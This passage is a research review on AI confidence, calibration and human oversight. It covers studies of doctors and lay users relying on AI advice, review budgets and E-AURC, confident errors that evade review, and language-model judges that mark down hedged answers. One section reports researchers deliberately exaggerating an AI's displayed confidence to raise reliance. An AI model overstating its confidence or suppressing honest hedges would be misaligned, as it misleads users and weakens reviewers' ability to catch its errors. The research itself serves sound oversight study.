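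Regular feedback doesn't guarantee that people will use calibrated confidence well. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose 30 cases with a simulated AI whose confidence matched its accuracy. After each case, the doctors saw the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. In these disagreements, they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

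A calibrated figure already gives the chance that a diagnosis is right, so a doctor's general trust in the AI should add little. But the researchers did not assign levels of trust at random, so other traits of the doctors may explain some of the difference. For example, more trusting doctors might also have been less sure of their own diagnoses.

### When exaggerated confidence helps

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people can do better when an AI appears more confident than its accuracy justifies. Their participants answered questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photo, sarcasm in online comments and people's incomes. Each task had 32 two-choice questions. The "AI" advice was really an average of earlier participants' answers, and it was roughly calibrated.

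This advice was right on 78% to 90% of questions, depending on the task, while people answering alone were right on 64% to 73%. But participants adjusted their responses only about half the time after seeing the advice.

Vodrahalli and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict how people respond to advice, then used them to find the most helpful way to change the displayed confidence. If $A$ is the log-odds of the original advice, the new probability is

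$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathrm{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A| + \beta)}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the stated confidence stays the same. A larger $\alpha$ stretches the log-odds, as a lower temperature would. A positive $\beta$ sets a minimum confidence, which is 73% when $\beta = 1$. These adjustments never change the recommended answer or the order of the questions by confidence.

The researchers then recruited 50 new people for each task and showed them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration made people's final answers more accurate and increased their confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks, with the largest gains where the advice was most accurate. In a repeat with British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings and 1.7 on the cities.

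This can happen without anyone becoming a better judge of the advice. Suppose someone is right 64% of the time alone, the advice is right 90% of the time, and the person follows it on a random half of the questions. Their accuracy is then 77%. If exaggerated confidence persuades them to follow it on a random 60% of questions, their accuracy rises to 79.6%. If the advice were right only 55% of the time, the same persuasion would lower their accuracy from 59.5% to 58.6%.

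Exaggerated confidence probably helped because it made people rely more on good advice that they had been underusing. It gave no information about how the advice arose, and because it kept the questions in the same order of confidence, it didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Greater reliance may also explain why overconfidence hurt in Li and colleagues' experiments, where the AI was only about five points more accurate than people working alone.

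Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and don't consider it ready for practical use. They gave participants no feedback on individual questions and did not study how people adapt over time. Li and Steyvers' results suggest that people who got feedback would soon learn to discount the exaggerated confidence.

### Why calibration may not be enough

People usually have their own view of a case as well as the AI's stated confidence. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that this can make even perfectly calibrated confidence hard to use. In its example, a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient has some confidence that the patient will benefit, and an AI gives its own estimate.

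Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational doctor follows a monotone rule, under which a doctor who treats one patient also treats any other patient for whom both the doctor's confidence and the AI's are at least as high. They prove that following this rule can prevent the doctor from making the best decisions.

Here is a case based on their proof, with 600 patients in six groups of 100. The table shows how many patients in each group would benefit from treatment:

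| Doctor's confidence | AI's estimate 40% | AI's estimate 50% | AI's estimate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | – | – |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | – |
| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. For example, 120 of the 300 patients it estimates have a 40% chance of benefiting would benefit. The doctor's confidence is informative too, because the share of patients who would benefit rises from 20% to 50% to 60% as that confidence increases.

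The best policy treats only the three groups in which 80 patients would benefit, and it is right for 480 of the 600 patients. However, it treats patients with medium confidence and an AI estimate of 50% but not those with high confidence and the same estimate, which no monotone rule allows. The best monotone rule treats both groups and is right for only 420 patients.

The problem is that the AI's estimates are calibrated on average but not for each level of the doctor's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez say that an AI is aligned with a person if the chance of a good outcome never falls when both confidences rise or stay the same:

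$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) \le P(Y=1 \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

Here $h$ is the person's confidence, $b$ is the AI's, and $Y = 1$ means a good outcome. If this always holds, some monotone rule combines the two confidence values at least as well as any other method.

One remedy is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the AI would show the correct estimate for each group, either 20% or 80%, and the doctor could treat everyone above 50%. Temperature scaling could not do this, because it would keep the 40% estimates below the 50% estimates. But multicalibration needs the doctor's confidence level as an input before the AI gives an estimate, and researchers need enough past outcomes at every level.

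Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for evidence in real decisions by analysing predictions from 471 people on the same four kinds of task that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. The cities task was the only one with nearly perfect alignment and the only one in which people with AI advice discriminated better than the AI alone. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

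### Testing alignment with a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, therefore deliberately varied alignment in an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and gave their confidence that it was red. Then they saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess.

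The AI was calibrated by design. For each probability it could show, one pile's share of red cards was above that figure and another's was below it by the same amount. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. In the least aligned group, participants tended to see too many black cards when a pile had more red cards than the AI's figure implied, and too many red cards when it had fewer. A second group saw an unbiased selection, and a third saw a selection biased the opposite way.

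A fourth group saw the same kind of cards as the least aligned group, but with multicalibrated AI figures. To fit these, the researchers used data from 302 of the participants. The maximum alignment error in the table is the largest fall in the chance of red between two combinations of confidence where it should have stayed level or risen:

| Cards shown | Maximum alignment error | Expected calibration error |
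|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI's figure | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's figure | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the AI's figure, with multicalibration | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The experiment compared each final guess with the best guess for that pile, which is always the majority colour. When people's first guess was wrong by this standard, those in the second and third groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. Yet the least aligned group had the lowest measured calibration error of the three groups without multicalibration.

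These comparisons don't isolate the AI's contribution, because the groups also saw different cards. In the better-aligned groups, the AI disagreed with people's first guesses more often, which gave it more chances to correct them. The multicalibration group is a cleaner test, since only the AI's figures changed. Its participants made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was already right, but weak when the first guess was wrong. Alignment seems to matter, but multicalibration has had only a small effect so far.

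### People's own confidence changes too

Multicalibration relies on past data about what a person's confidence means, which may change once people start working with an AI. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and stated their confidence each time. The AI was 80% accurate, with an average confidence of 80.4%. People working alone were about 64% accurate.

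People's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and some of this change remained afterwards. Immediate feedback weakened the effect. With feedback, the gap between people's confidence and the AI's was not significantly smaller in the last stage than at the start.

The AI was well calibrated, but it may have made many people worse at judging their own accuracy. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so any move towards its confidence increased their overconfidence. At the start, more confident people were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. This fell to 0.06 with the AI and 0.03 afterwards, neither of which differed significantly from zero. The initial correlation was weak, though, and because no group worked alone throughout, it is hard to know how much of the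 change came from practice.

If confidence drifts in this way, "high confidence" might mean something different after a month with the AI. A multicalibrated system would then need new data to stay aligned with its user.

### Learning when to rely on the AI

In principle, people could also learn from experience how to combine their own confidence with the AI's. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows mathematically that alignment can speed up this learning. The paper measures regret, the total benefit lost over $T$ decisions compared with always using the best rule.

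Suppose there are $|H|$ levels of human confidence and $|B|$ levels of AI confidence. Without alignment, the learner may need a separate decision for each combination, and in the worst case regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{|H|\,|B|\,T}$. With perfect alignment, the learner needs only one threshold for the AI's confidence at each level of human confidence, so regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{|H|\,T\log T}$, which doesn't depend on $|B|$. In the card game, which has four levels of human confidence and 13 of AI confidence, the learner would have to learn four thresholds instead of 52 separate decisions.

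The researchers tested this by running learning algorithms on data from the card game and from the four tasks about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. Algorithms that assumed alignment usually learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, even though the data were only partly aligned. The exception was the income task, where the chance of a high income did not rise steadily with the AI's estimate.

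These learners were computer programs, so the results don't show that people would learn faster. The theory also assumes that the learner sees the outcome whatever they decide, but a bank that refuses a loan, for example, never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### Knowing when a model is right without knowing why

By the end of Li and Steyvers' experiment, people correctly judged whether the overconfident AI was right 87% of the time. They had learned nothing about how it chose a colour, and its choice could not have depended on which colour had more dots, because the numbers were always equal. So people can become good at judging when a model is right without being able to predict or explain its answers.

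The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose a classifier, like the one in Colin and colleagues' study, tells wolves from huskies mainly by the background. It answers "wolf" with 95% confidence whenever there is snow, and in the test photos, 95% of the animals in snow are wolves. Its confidence on those photos is perfectly calibrated, and a user who relies on it will usually be right.

If the same user takes the classifier to a sled-dog race, nearly every animal in the snow will be a husky. The classifier will still answer "wolf" with 95% confidence and will almost always be wrong. Someone who knew that the classifier relied on snow could have predicted this before the race, but someone who knew only its confidence and past accuracy would have to see the mistakes first.

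## Does confidence show a reviewer where the errors are?

A reviewer who can't check every answer from a model usually checks the ones with the lowest confidence. How well this works depends on discrimination, meaning whether wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones, and not on calibration. Confidence scores can therefore be a good guide to where the errors are even when the model is badly overconfident.

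### Reviewing 200 answers out of 1,000

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check the 200 least confident and corrects every error among them. If those 200 contain 80 of the errors, 20 remain. A second model is equally accurate but much more confident, with a probability near 0.99 for almost every answer, and its errors are spread evenly across the confidence ranking. Its 200 least confident answers contain only 20 errors, so 80 remain. A score that rewards low predictive entropy would favour the second model, even though the reviewer misses four times as many of its errors.

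A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off for every possible review budget. Coverage is the share of answers that people accept without review, and selective risk is the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. At 80% coverage, the first model has a selective risk of 20/800, or 2.5%, and the second has 10%.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, summarise the curve by the area under it, the AURC, where lower is better. Even a perfect ranking has some area under its curve, because the errors have to come in as coverage approaches 100%. They therefore subtract the area for a perfect ranking to get the excess AURC, or E-AURC. If $r$ is the model's overall error rate, then

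$$\text{E-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*, \qquad \text{AURC}^* \approx r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

For the two models above, $r$ is 0.1 and the best possible area is about 0.005. The table assumes that the first model's errors fall evenly within the 200 reviewed answers and within the 800 accepted ones:

| Ranking | Errors caught | Errors that escape | Selective risk at 80% coverage | E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
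| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| First model | 80 | 20 | 2.5% | 0.028 |
| Second model | 20 | 80 | 10% | 0.095 |

In an example from Geifman and colleagues, a classifier was wrong on about 29% of CIFAR-100 images. Among the half of its answers with the highest confidence, about 6% were wrong. If every correct answer had ranked above every wrong one in confidence, they could have accepted about 71% of the answers without any errors.

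E-AURC is safest for comparing different rankings of the same answers. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points out that E-AURC still depends on the model's overall accuracy. For example, a random ranking scores 0.095 when 10% of the answers are wrong and 0.250 when 30% are.

### Why temperature scaling barely changes the order

With two classes, temperature scaling divides all the log-odds by the same number, so the answers stay in the same order of confidence. Log-odds of 1, 2 and 4 give confidences of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98 at a temperature of 1, and 0.62, 0.73 and 0.88 at a temperature of 2. The reviewer therefore gets the same 200 answers, and the same errors go unreviewed.

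With more classes, confidence depends on the gap between the top logit and each of the others:

$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k \ne \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}}-z_k)/T}}$$

Temperature affects small and large gaps differently, so the order can change. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes, which includes these two images:

| Image | Probabilities, largest first | Confidence at $T=0.3$ | At $T=1$ | At $T=3$ |
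|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |

Image A has a close runner-up class, which limits the model's confidence at low temperatures. Image B has three weaker alternatives, and a low temperature reduces their probabilities to nearly zero.

These reorderings seem to matter little in practice. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested three networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the E-AURC almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the E-AURC most, because it can move individual answers up or down the ranking.

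Some calibration methods worsen the ranking of answers by confidence. Histogram binning gives every answer in a bin the same confidence, so a reviewer has to choose among them at random. Rabanser and Papernot also cite evidence that Dirichlet calibration, which Scafarto and colleagues used before making heat maps, consistently worsens the ranking.

They also found that a ranking can get worse when the data change. As they added heavier corruption to photographs, the classifier fell further below the best possible curve. A review policy that works on familiar cases may therefore miss more errors on unfamiliar ones, where people probably need it most.

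### What a "confidence" field contained

Some software returns a number labelled "confidence" alongside the probabilities, and reviewers may not know how the software calculates it. Delaunay checked this field for seven typed decision models that run on Ollama, a program for using models on one's own computer. The documentation describes it only as showing how concentrated the probabilities are. In one version of Ollama, it was one minus normalised entropy, and three minor releases later it was a rescaled top probability:

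$$c_{\text{entropy}} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln K}, \qquad c_{\text{top}} = \frac{\max_k p_k - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $H$ uses natural logarithms. For the probabilities 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the first formula gives 0.632 and the second gives 0.844. If a hospital sent every case with a confidence below 0.7 to a nurse, this case would go to the nurse before the update but not after, even though the model's answer and probabilities had not changed. Neither number is the model's probability of being right or adds any information to the probabilities.

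For a fixed number of classes, the newer formula ranks answers in the same order as the top probability, but it misranked them when Delaunay merged classes. The models chose among three labels: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on superficial shortcuts, has only two labels, "follows" and "does not follow", so Delaunay added together the probabilities of the last two of the models' labels after Ollama had already calculated the confidence from all three.

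Suppose one answer has probabilities of 0.30 for "follows", 0.40 for "neither" and 0.30 for "contradicts". Merging the last two labels gives "does not follow" a probability of 0.70, but the confidence field still shows 0.10. Another answer, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, has a top probability of only 0.55 after merging, but its confidence is 0.33. A reviewer who uses the field would check the first answer before the second, although the second is less certain after merging.

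On HANS, ranking by the confidence field gave a worse E-AURC than ranking by the merged probability for all seven models. The smallest Tev1 model scored 0.191 with the confidence field and 0.136 with the merged probability. It was wrong on about 32% of the items, so a random order would score roughly 0.26. Ranking by the confidence field therefore lost over 40% of the merged probability's improvement over chance.

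### Errors that models are sure of

Even a correctly calculated ranking can't help with errors near the top, and recent language models make many of these. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six labs. Under the original scoring, 120 of the 167 wrong answers that included a confidence figure on the buried-evidence part of the test had one of at least 80%. A provisional rescoring, which accepted some answers first marked wrong, lowered that share from 72% to about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more for almost every answer, which gives a reviewer little basis for sorting them, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale.

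Confidence can even be higher on wrong answers than on right ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to identify a teenager's writing. For five, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. For three, Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok, a reviewer who checked the least confident answers would have found fewer errors than one who picked answers at random. The models seem to have treated an informal style as a sign of youth. These results come from a single, unusual task.

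An overconfident model can still rank its answers usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then to state its chance of success on each. Its probabilities were far too high, but more often than not it gave higher ones to the problems it went on to solve. A reviewer could therefore find them somewhat useful for deciding which proofs to read first. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the newer of its 15 models were not always better calibrated.

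Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that were not caused by gaps in a model's knowledge. They selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then changed the prompt slightly, for example by writing as a child with a school project. Some answers became wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. About a fifth of Mistral-7B's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, and about a fifth of the errors from the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of 0.9 or more.

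Sampling several answers to a question, a common way to expose uncertainty, misses mistakes that a model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them agreed with it. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, while other errors became much rarer.

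Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. On science questions for Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.46 for self-consistent errors, slightly worse than chance, and 0.88 for other errors. The low score follows almost automatically from the definition, because they selected self-consistent errors for their lack of variation. Still, if larger models mostly lose their inconsistent errors, this method will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

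A second model can help because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, to detect errors from the first model's internal activations, then added a second probe that used another model's activations. Adding the second probe raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 on the same science questions.

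*Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares similar probes with ordinary confidence for answers to financial questions. When a reviewer could check 20% of the answers, policies based on the models' outputs caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors, while picking answers at random would catch 20% on average. Probes caught 26% to 40%, but still missed most of the confident errors.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

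Using confidence to guide a review can be worthwhile, but it can miss confident errors. *Pinocchio* (2026) estimates uncertainty without access to a model's internals. In a financial test, the least certain half of the answers contained 83% of the errors. Of the 571 answers it labelled reliable, 27 were wrong. These figures were calculated from stored answers, without human reviewers.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole process with people, on the task of judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each of 1,918 sentences up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgments that agreed with the majority. The rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while the majority vote among people was right on 80.6%.

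On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people did better, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Using their votes for those sentences and the AI's judgments for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. From these figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 111 of them were among the 280. Reviewing 15% of the sentences therefore covered nearly half of the errors, three times as many as a random selection would. The other 125 or so went through unchecked. (The gain may be slightly flattering, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.)

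The reviewers also left about 80 of the 280 sentences wrong, unlike the perfect reviewer in the earlier example. Sending them more sentences would soon have stopped helping. Above a threshold of about 74%, people and the AI together did no better than the AI alone, because people were less accurate than the AI on its more confident judgments.

Confidence was useful for choosing which sentences people should check. But when people saw the AI's judgment together with its confidence, they did worse than unaided reviewers on sentences the AI had misjudged, even though the confidence was fairly well calibrated. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence worked better. It raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, without lowering it where the AI was wrong.

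With this evidence, majority votes brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since many reviewers could take part in several rounds. In a later round, when reviewers had more experience, the combination reached 90.3% without assistance. The evidence no longer helped them, and adding the AI's reasoning, judgment and confidence made them less accurate.

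Ranking answers by confidence also leaves out how much a review would help. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong, whether the reviewer can do anything about it, how much harm an error would cause and how long the check would take. Suppose an answer about a drug dose has a 5% chance of being wrong and one about a film's release date has a 40% chance. If an error in the dose would do a hundred times as much harm, the dose should be checked first, although a ranking by confidence would put it second.

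### Highlighting uncertain code

Highlighting the tokens to which a model gave a low probability might show reviewers of a long answer where to look. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 programmers and code from Codex, an OpenAI model of the time. Each programmer had up to ten minutes for each of three small tasks, which all came with code that contained errors. One piece of code had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens with a probability below about 0.69, and one had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

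To find those tokens, the researchers had asked other programmers to correct the same code. They highlighted any token that at least four out of six had changed. Across the three tasks, both kinds of highlighting covered about 200 characters.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
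| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens had no measurable benefit over plain code. Programmers left 74% of those tokens unchanged, compared with 77% of the same tokens without highlighting, so the highlights hardly affected what they edited. They finished significantly faster when the highlights marked likely edits than when they marked low-probability tokens. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, and the time limit cut many attempts short.

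One task was to convert a number to base 7. The code added an unwanted "0" to every result, and deleting it made the code pass the tests. Highlights for likely edits marked only the "0", while highlights for low-probability tokens marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return".

A low token probability often means only that the model had several acceptable ways to continue. A new variable could be called "total", "result" or "count", so each name gets a modest probability and none is a mistake. The same would be true of a newer, better model. The comparison shows what ideal highlights could do rather than what a real tool would do, because the researchers already knew how people had corrected that exact code.

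### Finding an error without understanding it

Even good highlights showed programmers where to look but not what was wrong. One programmer said they didn't know whether to delete the highlighted part, add to it or rewrite the whole line. In the base 7 task, deleting the "0" passed the tests but left the code wrong in one unusual case. Three of the nine people who saw the "0" highlighted submitted that incomplete fix. A similar share did so without the highlight, but people with the highlight submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average compared with 7.5 for plain code.

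A reviewer usually has to compare many errors to understand what caused them. Delaunay did this for the two smallest decision models on HANS. The models did reasonably well on most kinds of sentence but were right on only 16% to 21% of cases where the second sentence is a clause of the first and doesn't follow from it. For example, "If the judge resigned, the vote went ahead" doesn't imply "the judge resigned". Grouping the errors by sentence structure revealed this pattern, which a confidence score for each answer wouldn't show.

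Checking only the least confident answers also gives a reviewer a skewed sample that leaves out the most confident errors. Randomly checking a few of the other answers would help, but the reviewer would catch fewer errors overall. In the example with 1,000 answers, a reviewer who checked the 160 least confident answers and a random 40 of the rest would catch about 66 errors instead of 80, and fewer than two of those 66 would be confident errors.

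Some faults don't produce a wrong answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidate answers, then used separate questions to test whether they knew the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that supported the right one. For a DeepSeek model at a low reasoning setting, only 62% of the correct choices came with correct answers to both questions. A reviewer who checked only the final choices would mark the other 38% as sound. The model's average confidence was almost the same whether its choice was right or wrong, so ranking its choices by confidence would barely help a reviewer find the wrong ones.

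## Do assured answers and readable reasoning make language models easier to oversee?

Most people who use a language model never see its probabilities. They judge its confidence from features of the text, such as hedging, the length of the explanation and, where the software shows it, the model's reasoning. An assured tone or a clear explanation can make people more willing to accept an answer without helping them notice when it is wrong.

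### What people infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's confidence reaches the reader. They gave 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked for the chance that the answer was right. In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. The table gives the AUROC of the model's hidden probabilities and of the readers' estimates:

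| Model and questions | Model's probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, but the readers did only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

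In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure. They also varied the length, from a bare statement of confidence (about 9 words) to a full explanation (about 64 to 115 words, depending on the model). People trusted the assured answers more, which would be desirable if the tone were accurate. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the tone regardless of the model's real confidence.

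Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the trials where the tone happened to match the model's probability. On these trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and discriminated better than in the first experiment, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time.

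Telling a model to hedge can also make its explanation worse. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity" when asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. That reason for doubt would be false even if the hedge had matched the model's confidence.

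### Judges that mark down doubt

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how tone affects the grades. It used 2,000 answers to factual questions, each in three versions: a plain one, one with an assured phrase such as "very confidently", and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure". Like raising the temperature, hedging lowers the expressed confidence without changing the answer.

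The judges had a reference answer to compare with, so tone should have made no difference. These are the percentages of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Plain | Assured | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

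Four of the five judges accepted fewer answers when the answers were hedged. Assured phrases didn't lead the judges to accept more answers, so the judges weren't simply rewarding confidence. Human judges graded a sample of 100 answers and were right on 87.3% of the plain and assured versions and 87.0% of the hedged ones.

Hedging also made GPT-4o reject more of GPT-4's wrong answers, 88.6% compared with 82.1%. So GPT-4o graded hedged answers more harshly whether they were right or wrong.

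Such a judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first never hedges, while the second hedges on all 200 of its wrong answers and 200 of its right ones, so a reviewer could find every error by checking only those 400 answers. At GPT-4o's rates, the judge would accept about 777 of the first model's answers and 726 of the second's. The first model would score about five percentage points higher despite being less helpful, and training models on these grades would teach them not to hedge.

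Hedging can reverse the result of a comparison between two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. With hedges added, GPT-4o's answers won only 22.8% of the time.

More recent judges do better but are not immune. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, took pairs of answers where people had preferred one. They made the better answer less assertive and the worse one more so, then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. They tested length in a similar way:

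| Judge | Changed by assertiveness | Changed by length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 11.2% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 30.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.3% | 66.0% |
| Prometheus-7B (trained to judge) | 68.4% | 51.2% |

For reward models, which score answers during training, the assertiveness figures ranged from 6.3% to 28.1%. The smaller percentages may be partly noise. Across all twelve biases in the study, Claude's verdict changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. The rewriting also changed both answers at once, so its effect could come from a penalty for hedging, a reward for assertiveness, or both.

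The same preference could affect decisions about people. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scoring job interviews rated confident answers 3.276 on average and hedged answers 2.610.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to find the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. For each puzzle, participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either written or a heat map. They could change their own answer each time:

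| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they saw its explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. Everyone saw the explanation last, though, so some of the added confidence could have come from looking at the puzzle a third time.

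Explanations were much more useful for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on exactly six:

| What people saw | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
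| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the group that saw the AI's own explanations did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. Readers can check a written argument about a logic question line by line, whereas a written account of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. But the visual explanations came from other models, so their quality may also have differed. Even in the best group, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

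Experts may pay little attention to a confidence figure when they have better evidence. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, teams answered a question, saw the answers, confidence figures and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

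The systems' confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched answers. A researcher watched recordings of the games and noted the team's apparent reason for each decision. Teams relied on agreement with or between the AI systems in 54.8% of cases, on their own knowledge in 35.0%, and on confidence in only 2.2%. When they followed confidence, they were right 52.3% of the time.

Ignoring the confidence figures may have been sensible, because different people had built the systems and 90% from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another. For instance, when asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%.

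Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. But they also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right. The study was observational, so the better explanations may have come with easier questions.

### Scoring a reasoning trace

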